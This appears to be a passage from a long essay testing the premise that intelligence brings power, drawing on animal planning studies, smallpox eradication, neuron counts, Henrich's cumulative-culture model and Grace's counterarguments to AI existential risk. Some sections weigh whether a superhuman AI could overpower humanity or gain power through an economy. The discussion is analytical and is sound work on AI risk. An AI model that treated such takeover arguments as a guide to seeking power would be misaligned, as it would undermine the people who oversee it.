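Several experiments suggest that planning is not unique to humans, and the cognitive niche does not require it to be. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call tested five bonobos and five orangutans that had learned to use a tool to get food from an apparatus. They blocked the apparatus and let each ape choose from a mixture of suitable and unsuitable tools. They then moved the ape to another room and let it back in an hour later. The apes took suitable tools away and brought them back more often than expected by chance, and a further test extended the wait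 to 14 hours. The apes did worse in a control that had no apparatus and gave them food just for bringing the tool. Mulcahy and Call concluded that the apes were saving tools for a future need.

In 2017, Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported a similar result for five ravens that had learned to open a box with a stone tool. The experimenters took the box away and later offered the birds a tray of objects that included the tool. The ravens usually chose it and kept it until the box came back. They also saved tokens to exchange for food, and succeeded even with a delay of 17 hours. Ravens do not normally use tools or barter in the wild, so Kabadayi and Osvath argued that the birds have a general ability to plan, separate from their instinct for hiding food.

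Jonathan Redshaw, Alex Taylor and Thomas Suddendorf objected that the ravens had already earned food with the same objects many times. The birds may have picked these objects because they had learned to value them, without thinking about the future. In 2018 Johan Lind simulated both the ape and the raven experiments with a program that learns only by association. The program assigned value to the tool because food had followed it in the past, and it reproduced the main patterns in both sets of results. The two experiments therefore cannot rule out that the animals learned in this way, though the simulation does not show that they did.

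In a 2020 experiment by Markus Boeckle and colleagues, New Caledonian crows saw one of several devices, chose a tool five minutes later and got access to the device ten minutes after that. They chose the tool that fitted the device and ignored tools that had been useful before, which is harder to explain by a general liking for useful objects. The crows might still have learned by association which tool goes with which device. Even if all these animals were planning, they were planning for the next day at most, and for a task they had already practised.

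### The eradication of smallpox

People have made much longer plans and carried them out in groups of many thousands. The campaign against smallpox is one of the best-documented examples. The disease had infected people for more than three thousand years, and *40 Years without Smallpox* puts the deaths in the twentieth century alone at 300 million. Natural selection may have favoured people who resisted it, but the severe form still typically killed 16 to 25 per cent of unvaccinated people who caught it. Selection could not have worked towards a world without the virus, because survivors could not have adapted to a world that had not yet existed.

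In 1966 the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization (WHO), adopted the goal of eradicating smallpox within ten years. *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the WHO's official history of the campaign (1988), estimates that 10 to 15 million people a year were then catching it, in 31 countries. Delegates debated the budget for three days and passed it with two votes to spare, as Henderson and Klepac recount in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (2013), an interview with D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign. The delegates had reason to hesitate, because attempts to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever and yaws had failed, and the campaign against malaria was failing too after enormous spending.

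Smallpox was a better target than any of these. It lived only in humans, and nobody carried it for long without symptoms. Survivors had almost lifelong immunity, and the rash made cases easy to recognise. An effective vaccine had long existed. The first plan was to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of the population in every country, so that the virus would run out of people to infect.

That plan worked in some countries and failed in others, probably because unvaccinated people tended to live near one another. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* describes a 1969 survey of Central Java, where health workers had vaccinated more than 95 per cent of 23 million people. More than 1,700 people caught smallpox there that year, nearly all of them people the vaccinators had missed. Lane, who worked on the African campaign, reports in *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication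 of Smallpox* (2006) that 33 people in the Nigerian city of Abakaliki fell ill soon after teams had successfully vaccinated 88 per cent of the population.

A shortage of vaccine led to a better method of fighting smallpox. In December 1966 a missionary in eastern Nigeria told William Foege, an American doctor working on the eradication campaign, about cases in a remote village. Foege's team had few supplies and had to decide how best to use them. They vaccinated people in the village and along the nearby roads, and the outbreak ended within four weeks, after 19 cases. Missionaries with a radio network helped them find two more outbreaks, which they stopped in the same way. By the end of June 1967 smallpox had apparently stopped spreading in the region, although the teams had vaccinated only 750,000 of its 12 million people, according to *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, the official history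 by Frank Fenner, Henderson and others.

Research on how the disease spreads explained why this worked. Lane reports that a smallpox patient rarely infected as many as three other people, while a child with measles often infected six or more. Most infections required long face-to-face contact with someone who already had the rash and was usually too ill to travel. Vaccination could also prevent the disease if given within about three days of exposure. A team that found a case quickly could therefore end the chain of infection by vaccinating everyone around the patient before many of them became infectious.

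Foege and his colleagues also worked out when to act. In the National Communicable Disease Center's *The SEP Report* (1969), they compared smallpox cases in West and Central Africa by month. For every case in September, the low point of the year, there were on average 27 cases in the next eleven months, compared with only five for every case in April. Since the virus lived only in people, almost every later case descended from an earlier one in the region. Stopping a chain of infection in September would therefore prevent about five times as many cases as stopping one in April.

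Foege proposed the new strategy, called surveillance and containment, in June 1968, and teams began applying it across the region that September. They searched for cases, traced the source of each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it. Reported cases had already fallen from 10,813 in 1967 to 5,344 in 1968. In early 1969 they were 88 per cent lower than a year earlier, and the usual seasonal rise did not come. *Smallpox eradication in West and Central Africa* (Foege, Millar and Henderson, 1998) reports that the region's last cases occurred in May 1970.

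It is hard to say how much of this success came from the new strategy, because mass vaccination continued alongside it. The countries that adopted the new strategy gave 34 per cent more vaccinations in late 1968 than a year earlier. Places that mass vaccination had not reached provide better evidence. Lane reports that seven of Sierra Leone's 13 districts were free of smallpox before their mass campaigns were due to start. In West Java, officials tried different combinations of the two methods in three districts and came to prefer surveillance and containment.

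Henderson gave more credit to better vaccine than to surveillance and containment. He estimated that at least 80 per cent of the vaccines intended for the campaign in 1967 were seriously substandard. By 1973 all of them met the standard, and the freeze-dried form could survive for a month at 37°C. Four countries in eastern Africa eliminated smallpox before they could set up surveillance and containment. He also pointed out that the 1966 plan had already included that strategy, so Foege's team discovered how much it could do but did not invent it. Whichever mattered more, people found out why vaccination was failing and fixed the problem.

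The smallpox campaign had to keep adjusting its methods. In India, reports from health centres arrived too late for teams to contain outbreaks, so some 130,000 health workers went from village to village looking for cases. India recorded its last case little more than 18 months after the first search. The last case of the severe form of the disease was in Bangladesh in October 1975. The milder form was nearly gone from Ethiopia when it reached Somalia, which had apparently had no smallpox for 14 years. Khan, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia’s Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977*, count 3,255 cases in those outbreaks. The WHO and the Somali government raised the number of field staff from 381 in March 1977 to 3,301 in June and paid rewards to people who reported cases. The last natural infection anywhere was found on 26 October 1977, less than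 ten months after the campaign's ten-year target date.

Doctors have found no case since, apart from a 1978 outbreak in Birmingham, England, which came from a laboratory. Foege admitted in *Confronting emerging infections* (1998) that the campaign's planners had not known how to eradicate smallpox when they began.

### Expansion that nobody planned

Few human achievements have had a clear global goal. Richard Ngo observes that humanity's conquest of the world did not require anyone to plan over centuries. Many individuals each extended their influence by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring slightly further, and the gains added up. He treats the scale of an agent's goals as separate from its ability to plan. On this view, human history is weak evidence that a very capable agent would pursue distant, large-scale goals.

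Ngo is right about the expansion, which resembles natural selection in one respect. People planned each boat and spear, and others copied the ones that worked. Because each improvement was useful by itself, nobody had to plan more than a step or two ahead.

Local planning is enough to transform a planet, but it tends to stop when the next step brings too little benefit to the people who would have to take it. Some kinds of control, such as eradicating a disease, need a longer view. Smallpox was eradicated more than 175 years after Edward Jenner demonstrated vaccination, and governments' interest in the disease rose and fell with the number of cases. In the 1960s, many health officials in West and Central Africa thought a few remaining cases mattered little beside their other problems, which was reasonable for someone responsible for one poor country. Only people trying to eliminate the disease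 everywhere had reason to put so much effort into the last few cases.

### Reflexes that reach a goal

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that a system may not need to plan even locally. She imagines a machine made of a huge set of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". With the right rules, it could reliably tidy a house without searching for new ways to do it. She calls such systems "weak pseudo-agents" and places them on a spectrum. A thermostat is at one end, and a system that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit is far toward the other. Grace thinks people may often prefer to build AI systems well short of that extreme, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

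Some animals achieve a great deal by instinct. In the 1960s the Swedish zoologist Lars Wilsson played recordings of running water to captive beavers, and they piled sticks and mud over the loudspeaker. In a real stream this response keeps the pond full, because the sound of running water usually means the dam is leaking.

Reliable results are therefore not proof of planning. But good reflexes come either from a designer who thought ahead or from a long history of selection or learning, and they can fail when circumstances change. Mass vaccination had this problem in some countries. Under pressure to raise their totals, teams vaccinated schoolchildren again and again because the children were easy to reach, while many other people remained unvaccinated. Foege's team could change the rule because they were comparing its results with its intended goal.

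Much of the work that followed was still routine, and a vaccinator did not have to know why the team had chosen that village. Henderson recalled that a new vaccinator needed no more than 15 minutes' training with the two-pronged needle and could then easily vaccinate 500 people a day.

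## Do individual brains or accumulated culture explain human success?

A new vaccinator could learn to use the two-pronged needle in 15 minutes because other people had already spent years developing the needle and the vaccine. Nearly everything people do depends in the same way on knowledge they did not work out themselves. The second step of Carlsmith's argument attributes human impact to both cognitive abilities and this inherited culture. If the abilities matter most, an agent with more of them should be able to do more, but if the culture matters most, a more intelligent agent without it might achieve very little.

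Humans may have succeeded because a human brain solves problems better than an ape's, or because of cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that people improve over generations beyond what one individual could invent. These explanations overlap, since people need brains to learn a culture, but they imply different effects from extra intelligence.

### Neurons in the cortex

An African elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's. Biologists have often compared each animal's brain with the size expected for its body instead. Humans come first by that measure, with brains seven or eight times the expected size. But the same measure puts capuchin monkeys above great apes, although great apes behave more flexibly.

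Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, tested a simpler measure, the number of neurons. They ground up the brain of one adult male elephant in detergent into an even suspension of cell nuclei, stained the nuclei from neurons, and counted samples under a microscope. The elephant had 257 billion neurons, three times the human total, but 97.5 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Its cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that is important for reasoning and planning, had only 5.6 billion, compared with about 16.3 billion in the human cortex.

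Gorillas and orangutans have about half as many cortical neurons as humans, the second-highest count among primates, according to Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*. In most mammals, species with more neurons also have larger neurons, spaced further apart. Primate neurons stay small as their number grows, so a large primate's cortex holds many more neurons than an elephant's cortex of twice the weight. On this account, the human brain has no special design and is what one would expect of a very large primate brain.

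Researchers disagree about how many cortical neurons whales have. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, which counted cells in thin slices of tissue, reports an average of 37.2 billion in ten long-finned pilot whales, almost twice the human figure obtained by the same method. An earlier study using that method found 12.8 billion in the minke whale. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted only 3.2 billion in a minke whale by the grinding method, and they think the earlier researchers sampled too little tissue. They examined half of one animal's brain and doubled the result, but individual variation is unlikely to explain so large a gap. If the higher counts are right, the number of cortical neurons cannot explain why humans build cities and pilot whales do not.

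The number of neurons in the cortex also varies greatly between people. A review, *The uniqueness of the human brain*, describes three studies that found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and in each study the highest individual count was at least about double the lowest. Some of that spread may be measurement error. But the average human has about twice as many cortical neurons as a gorilla, and some people may have twice as many as others who live in much the same way. Neuron number may be necessary for human abilities but not enough to explain what humans have done with them.

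### Apes and two-year-olds

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same cognitive tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two quantities was larger, or using a stick to reach something. The children and the chimpanzees both got 68 per cent of these right, and the orangutans 59 per cent. Other tests were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a demonstrated solution. The children got about 74 per cent of these right, the chimpanzees 36 per cent and the orangutans 33 per cent.

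Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, which develop before any general advantage in reasoning. Critics have pointed out that humans ran all the tests, so the apes had to read another species' signals, while the children had grown up around people who pointed at things. This objection applies more to the social scores than to the physical ones, where the apes did well despite any disadvantage.

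The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is the best-known advocate of the cultural explanation. In *The Secret of Our Success*, a lecture on his book of the same name, Henrich (2016) says that humans become much smarter between the ages of two and a half and 25, while apes do not. He attributes much of this to culture, which gives people ready-made ways of thinking. A child who learns a number system, or the idea of a wheel or a spring, acquires a mental tool that took many people a long time to invent. The Oksapmin of New Guinea traditionally counted to 27, while some people trained on an abacus can do rapid arithmetic by imagining one.

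However, the human brain keeps developing for about two decades, which could account for part of the improvement. Nobody can test this by raising children without culture, but some families have tried the opposite experiment and raised a chimpanzee at home. In the late 1940s Keith and Catherine Hayes brought up a chimpanzee called Viki and spent years trying to teach her to speak, but she learned only about four words. Chimpanzees have poor control of their voices, so later researchers used signs and symbols, and their apes learned up to a few hundred. Children in similar surroundings learn thousands of words and go on to learn much else through them, so the same culture has very different effects on different brains.

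### Burke and Wills at Cooper Creek

Robert Burke and William Wills led an expedition across Australia in 1860 and 1861, and were stranded at Cooper Creek on the way back. They did not know how to fish or hunt there, and for a time they lived on fish that the local Yandruwandha people gave them. They also saw the Yandruwandha making bread from nardoo, an aquatic fern, and began making it themselves. Nardoo contains thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and without that vitamin the body cannot use the nutrients in food. The BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?* explains that the Yandruwandha roasted the spores, ground the flour with water and exposed the cakes to ash, and that each step made the thiaminase less harmful. The explorers had not learned the whole method, so they starved even though they ate their fill. Burke and Wills died, but their companion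 John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in until a rescue party came.

Henrich argues that any local adolescent could have done what these men could not, and that general intelligence did not save them. The case is good evidence for the value of local knowledge, because it compares people with similar brains in the same place. But it does not compare humans with other apes, and the men were exhausted and had only a few months. In his lecture slides, Henrich states flatly that the secret "is not our intelligence". In an article published by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation where he was a senior fellow, he says more moderately that intelligence "isn't the whole story, or the most important part of the story."

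The first people to make nardoo safe had no existing recipe to follow. Henrich thinks that much knowledge of this kind builds up without anyone understanding it. Learners prefer to copy people who are skilled, healthy or successful, and they copy the whole procedure because they cannot tell which parts matter. If a cook happens to add a step that helps, her family does better and others copy her. Over many generations, a group can arrive at a method that looks designed. Cooks in Central America, for example, boiled maize with lime or ash for thousands of years before anyone knew that this releases the vitamin niacin. When Europeans adopted maize without that step, many people who lived on it developed pellagra, a disease caused by niacin deficiency.

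This process resembles natural selection more than planning, so some human control of the environment came from people who could not have explained why their methods worked. Clarke and Heyes (2016), reviewing Henrich's book in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, are sympathetic to his general view that the products of cumulative culture, not individual cleverness, let humans live in so many habitats. But blind accumulation cannot be the whole explanation, because the Yanomamö armadillo hunters understood what they were doing, and so did Molina and Rowland.

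### The long delay

Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* living about 300,000 years ago had brains about as large as ours, although the shape of the skull went on changing. Farming began about 12,000 years ago and writing about 5,000 years ago, so people lived by hunting and gathering for about 96 per cent of the species' existence. If individual intelligence were enough to explain human success, its largest effects would probably have appeared much sooner.

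The delay was only partial, since hunters probably contributed to the extinction of many large mammals long before farming began. Hunter-gatherers had also spread from Africa to Australia and the Arctic, with few genetic adaptations to each new environment. Climate may explain part of the delay, since some anthropologists argue that the last ice age was too cold, dry and changeable for farming.

Culture also long predates farming. In 2024 Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault compared stone tools from the past 3.3 million years by counting the steps needed to make them. They found that about 600,000 years ago, before *Homo sapiens* appeared, toolmaking became clearly more complex than anything an untaught individual was likely to invent. A cultural explanation of human success therefore also has to explain why farming came so much later.

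Accumulated culture can explain humans' growing success through compounding. More knowledge feeds more people, and more people make and preserve more discoveries, so growth is slow for a long time and then very fast. World population was perhaps 5 million when farming began and is about 8 billion now. Individual brainpower does not explain the past 12,000 years as well, because human brains have not grown in that time. But it may still explain why the compounding began in humans and not in chimpanzees.

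Henrich thinks brains and culture drove each other's growth. Once human ancestors had useful skills to learn, those whose brains were better at learning and remembering them left more offspring, and their descendants then added more skills. Cooking, for instance, made food easier to digest, which allowed smaller guts and freed energy for a larger brain. If he is right, it makes little sense to ask how much of human success is due to each, because human brains are partly a product of culture.

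### Which animals can build on what others know?

A species has cumulative culture only if its members can learn something from others and then improve on it. In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues tested for this ability with a puzzle box that had three stages, each building on the one before and giving a better reward. They gave it to groups of capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees, and children aged three and four.

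After 30 hours with each of four groups of chimpanzees, one of the 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage and four more had reached the second. After 53 hours with two groups of capuchins, none had reached the third stage and two had reached the second. The children had only two and a half hours and were in groups of no more than five, yet in five of the eight groups at least two children reached the third stage.

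The children taught one another by explaining what to do, copied one another's actions, and gave away some of the stickers they had won. Children who received more of this help got further. Dean and colleagues saw no teaching among the chimpanzees or capuchins, which mostly treated the box as a way to get food for themselves. A child who explains how to turn a dial uses both language and a willingness to cooperate. Carlsmith's broad sense of intelligence includes both, so the experiment does not show that social skills are separate from intelligence in that sense.

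Two studies in 2024 made the gap between humans and other animals look smaller. Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box containing sugar. To reach it, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which earned no reward, and then push a red tab. Bees without a demonstrator never solved it, even when they had access to the box for up to 24 days. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily adding a reward after the first step. When untrained bees then foraged beside the demonstrators, five of 15 learned the whole sequence without that extra reward.

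Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues worked with 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, hold open a drawer, put the ball in and close the drawer. None managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, and over the next three months 14 others learned the skill.

Bees and chimpanzees can therefore learn from others something they had failed to invent. In both cases, however, humans supplied the invention, and neither study showed the animals improving it. Also in 2024, Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues found signs that wild chimpanzees may slowly improve on inventions. They compared behaviour with genetic evidence of past migration and found that populations that used sets of several tools together tended to have exchanged migrants. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued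 in the same year that accumulation is not unique to humans, but that human culture is open-ended and can keep extending into new areas, while animal traditions soon stop.

### A model of lost skills

Populations can also lose accumulated culture. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while people 200 kilometres to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) traces some of the losses in the archaeological record. At the Rocky Cape site, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 by 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago, though stone tools became slightly finer over the same period.

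Henrich proposed that isolation had left too few people to keep the hardest skills alive. In his model, everyone in the new generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the old one. Most do worse than their teacher, because they misunderstand or forget things, and a few do better through luck or experiment. Three numbers determine what happens to the average:

- α is the copying loss, or how far the most likely result falls short of the teacher's skill.
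- β is the spread of copying outcomes, or how much learners differ from one another.
- N is the number of learners in contact with one another.

Henrich assumed that results follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long tail on the side of high skill. The best of N people drawn from it is expected to be β(0.577 + ln N) above the most likely result, where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. The next generation starts from that best person and loses α. The change in each generation is therefore:

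*change in mean skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)*

Skill grows only if the gain from having a good teacher exceeds the copying loss, which requires N to be above a threshold:

*N\* = exp(α/β − 0.577)*

The table shows the threshold for skills of different difficulty and the change in mean skill when the pool of learners falls from 4,000 to 1,000, the drop Henrich uses as an illustration.

| Copying loss divided by spread (α/β) | Threshold N* | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 1,000 learners |
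|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (easier skill) | About 31 | +4.87β | +3.48β |
| 6 | About 230 | +2.87β | +1.48β |
| 8 (harder skill) | About 1,670 | +0.87β | −0.52β |

The same fall in numbers slows improvement in the easier skills and causes the hardest one to begin declining. This matches the archaeological record, in which stone tools improved and bone tools vanished. Henrich estimated that a typical Tasmanian skill had 800 to 1,000 learners. He started with a population of about 4,000 and excluded children and the sex that did not practise the skill. For the lower figure, he also excluded older people.

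In this model, better learning can make up for a smaller population. Halving α/β from 8 to 4 reduces the threshold from about 1,670 people to 31. A species that copied much more accurately than its rivals could therefore sustain complex skills in a single small band. This is one way a modest change in the brain could have very large effects, as Bostrom supposes, although the effects would come through culture.

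A population also needs some variation among learners to improve, even though most errors are useless. If everyone makes the same mistakes, β is small and nobody is likely to surpass the teacher.

### Does population size explain the losses?

Other archaeologists had attributed the Tasmanian record to people's choices. Some argued that grease and ochre kept people warmer than clothes did in a damp climate, or that seals were a better source of food than fish. Henrich replied by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, where the maritime climate is similar but colder. People there used nets, bows, barbed spears and sewn clothing, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. Their population was at least twice Tasmania's, and they stayed in contact with larger groups to the north.

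Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, rejected both the model and its use in archaeology. They objected mainly that people rarely learn from the most skilled person available. Studies of small societies suggest that children mostly learn from their parents, and later from a variety of others. In simulations where everyone copied a parent, or copied whatever was most common, larger populations were no more skilful than small ones. When people copied at random, population size affected skill only within a certain range.

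Henrich had anticipated part of this. He considered a version of the model in which people copy the best performer only some of the time and their parents the rest, and found that this slows the change without moving the threshold. But that version assumes that learners neither gain nor lose skill, on average, by copying their parents. If they lose some each time, as they do when they copy anyone else, learning from parents makes matters worse. Henrich also argued that it was cautious to assume people always choose the best teacher, because skills that decline even then will certainly decline when people choose badly. That is a reasonable argument about loss, but it does not establish that population size determines the loss.

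Vaesen and colleagues also objected to the assumption that a shrinking population gives up difficult skills for easier ones, since people could practise more instead. If a village's nets bring in 90 fish a day where they used to bring in 100, the village may also have fewer people to feed and no reason to change its methods. The definition of complexity also matters. Henrich treats a complex skill as one that is hard to copy, but the economist Herbert Simon defined complexity by how much the parts of a thing depend on one another. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, found that population plays a much smaller role under Simon's definition.

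The shape of the curve is another weakness, and *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* notes that other researchers had already raised it. With a Gumbel distribution, increasing the pool from 1,000 to 4,000 raises the expected best performer by about 1.1 standard deviations. A normal distribution has a thinner tail, so the same increase raises the expected best performer by only about 0.4 standard deviations.

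Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that their critics had attacked two early papers, misunderstood them and ignored much of the later evidence. They also said that several of the studies cited against them had used census figures for peoples in close contact with their neighbours, and that such figures are a poor measure of how many people were learning from one another. The critics, Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), answered in *Reply to Henrich et al* that they had never denied that population size can matter, so the two sides agreed on that point. Their objection was to using population size to explain the archaeological record.

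Comparisons between societies give mixed results. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd studied ten island societies in Oceania and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, found the same for the food-getting tools of 40 farming and herding peoples. Mark Collard, who led that study, was also one of the 2016 critics. However, *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* mentions anthropological evidence of small populations that kept highly complex technologies.

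A loss of skills in north-west Greenland had a clearer cause. In the 1820s an epidemic struck the isolated Polar Inuit and killed many of the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fishing spears. The survivors, whose brains were no different from their parents', went without this useful equipment for about 40 years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them to make it again.

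### Experiments with group size

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of the number of teachers. Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna divided 100 people into ten generations and asked them to reproduce a picture with a complicated image-editing program. Each person saw the finished work and written advice of either one member of the previous generation or five. By the tenth generation, everyone with five teachers was more skilled than anyone with one. In a second experiment with another 100 people, the first generation consisted of trained experts. Skill declined in both conditions, but people with five teachers declined more slowly and ended at a higher level.

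Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) put 366 men into groups of two, four, eight or 16 to play a computer game. They showed the players how to make a simple arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net, then let them look at what other members of their group had made. Larger groups lost less of what they had learned, improved their designs more often, and were more likely to keep both tools in use.

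Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, found the opposite when people made paper planes over several generations. Flight distance improved most in the smaller populations. This conflicts with Henrich's equation, in which a larger population (N) always helps. The larger populations may have improved less because people who have several designs to study in a limited time learn less from each. Extra teachers may help most when a task is hard to work out alone and learners have time to compare what they are taught.

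These experiments show that people with similar brains can achieve very different results depending on whom they can learn from. But because all of them held individual ability roughly constant or left it to chance, they cannot show that ability matters less than contact with others.

### A genius in the Stone Age

Grace uses the cultural explanation to challenge a common way of arguing about AI. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks from across the ocean, furniture and electronics. Much of Bob's power came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, rather than his own. Bob's society also coordinates much better, through banks and instant messages, while Alice might occasionally attend a large meeting of tribes.

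Grace concludes that a machine exactly as intelligent as one human should not be expected to do much better alone than a Stone Age genius. For the same reason, a machine twice as intelligent as any person would not have technology twice as good. It would be able to buy a somewhat larger share of the same technology as everyone else. (Whether clever individuals gain power within a society is a separate matter.)

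Her other example is the Manhattan Project, in which about a hundred thousand people worked for several years to build the first atomic bombs. It took that many people and that long even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the century. Grace thinks that people who imagine a slightly superhuman machine quickly inventing superior weapons are confusing what one person can do with what a society can do, and are wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

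That comparison fits work that can be divided among many people, such as building the plants that separated uranium, but it fits less well where progress depends on the best individual. Grace gives the example of mathematical problems ranked by difficulty. If several people can solve problems at level 9 but nobody can solve one at level 10, society can't solve a level 10 problem either. A machine that reached level 10 would be only slightly better than the best mathematician, yet ahead of all humanity at that task.

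Her argument is strongest against the idea that one new agent, a little more intelligent than a human, could overpower everyone else by thinking. It is much weaker against the general claim, which also covers groups such as the hundred thousand people who built the bomb.

### What new agents could inherit

Culture also depends on unusual minds. Chimpanzees raised in human homes had access to much of the same knowledge as a child, but they could not absorb most of it or pass it on. Henrich agrees that brains matter in this way, since his theory requires natural selection to have favoured better learners. The cultural explanation therefore gives a different account of which abilities mattered, with more weight on learning from others and cooperating with them and less on solving problems alone. Carlsmith's definition of intelligence includes all of these abilities.

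An agent that people built could read what people have written, including instructions for most technologies and the reasoning behind them, so it would not have to start where Alice did. Grace guesses that AI systems would be better than humans at absorbing this knowledge and at coordinating. If she is right and accumulated culture explains human success, AI systems may be in an even stronger position than an argument from individual intelligence would suggest.

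She notes, however, that written knowledge is incomplete. People also learn by living among others and copying their habits, and some knowledge exists only in objects. A factory's owner benefits from its designers' thinking, even if nobody ever wrote it down. New agents might learn some of this the same way if people gave them similar opportunities, but people might refuse.

Software could differ most from people in how it shares skills. A human expert needs years to train a student, who usually ends up knowing less, while a computer can copy a program exactly. The copying loss in Henrich's equation is then zero, so even a single agent could preserve a skill indefinitely and need not lose it as people in Greenland lost kayaks.

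Exact copying prevents loss without producing anything new. If the copies also make the same mistakes, the spread β is zero, like the loss, and mean skill does not change however many copies there are. A thousand identical agents may search faster than one, but they would be less useful to one another than a thousand people with different ideas. To improve, they would have to experiment or start from different experience, and then pass on whatever worked. Programs can also do this, so the limit is not permanent, but the number of copies is a poor measure of how much a group could discover.

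It is uncertain how much these advantages would add. If cumulative culture was the threshold that set humans apart, an agent that accumulates knowledge faster might be just one more very productive contributor to the human stock of knowledge. But Bostrom has argued that humans are probably about the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation, because they started one as soon as they were able. If so, human ways of learning and sharing knowledge are probably far from the best possible, and better ones could matter a great deal even without a second threshold.

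Access to society also depends on the people already in it. Bob can use his inheritance because he can own things, earn wages and sign contracts. Grace points out that an AI system may have none of these rights, and that the income from its work may go to its owners. If most power comes from taking part in an economy, people can restrict what an intelligent newcomer does there, at least while it needs their cooperation.

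## Do more intelligent beings and groups have more power?

If people can hold back an intelligent newcomer by denying it rights and trade, intelligence does not automatically bring power. Among animals, greater intelligence often does not come with greater power, as in Carlsmith's example of chimpanzees and mice. Grace adds that elephants do not rule gnats. An elephant can push over a tree that no gnat could move, but because of its weight rather than its intelligence. If power rose steadily with intelligence, the most intelligent animals should have a weaker form of human dominance, but none does.

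### Brains and survival in new places

Intelligence is more consistently related to survival than to control. In 2005 Daniel Sol and colleagues examined more than 600 cases in which people had released birds outside their native range. Species with large brains for their body size were more likely to establish themselves, apparently because they were more willing to try new ways of feeding. Sol and colleagues later found a similar pattern in mammals. However, in 2016 Alejandro González-Voyer and colleagues compared 474 mammal species and found that those with relatively large brains had longer pregnancies and smaller litters, which made them more vulnerable to extinction. They found no direct benefit of brain size to offset this.

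Relative brain size is only a rough guide to intelligence, but these results suggest that a somewhat better brain can help an animal cope with its surroundings without giving it much control over them. Extensive control appeared only once. This fits the idea of a threshold, but one case is not enough to distinguish a threshold from a curve of power against intelligence that is nearly flat for most animals and very steep near the human level. Minds beyond the human level would gain much more power if the curve is steep, but they might not if there is a threshold.

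The philosopher Magnus Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, thinks humans crossed a threshold when they gained conceptual understanding, a step from zero to one that can happen only once. People went from knowing nothing about natural selection to having a detailed account of how life developed, and he doubts that any later refinement of biology could be as revolutionary. He cites the economist Robin Hanson, who made essentially the same point against the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to humans as humans are to goldfish.

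However, the largest advance in understanding does not always bring the largest gain in power. Darwin's theory explained how species arise but gave breeders little they could use. More than a century later, biologists learned to cut and splice genes, which greatly increased their power to alter living things. Even if Vinding is right that the basic discoveries of biology have already been made, applying them could still change a great deal.

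### Test scores, income and elected office

Comparing members of one society avoids some of the difficulties of comparing species, because the members share a language, technology and laws. Psychologists can measure part of what Carlsmith means by intelligence with tests of reasoning, vocabulary and spatial ability. These tests leave out most of the abilities people use to communicate and cooperate, so they may understate the effects of intelligence in his broader sense.

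In 2007 Tarmo Strenze combined studies that had tested people's intelligence when they were young and recorded how they fared later. Across 31 samples with nearly 60,000 people, the correlation between test scores and income was about 0.2, which means that differences in scores account for about 4 per cent of the variation in income. Scores correlated more strongly with occupational status (about 0.4) and education (more than 0.5). School grades and parents' social position predicted success almost as well as intelligence did.

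Test scores are even less closely related to wealth than to income. Jay Zagorsky (2007) studied 7,403 Americans in early middle age and found that their scores had a correlation of 0.30 with income but only 0.16 with wealth. After he adjusted for other differences between people, he found no detectable relation between scores and wealth. That adjustment may hide part of the effect, since some of those differences, such as schooling, partly result from intelligence.

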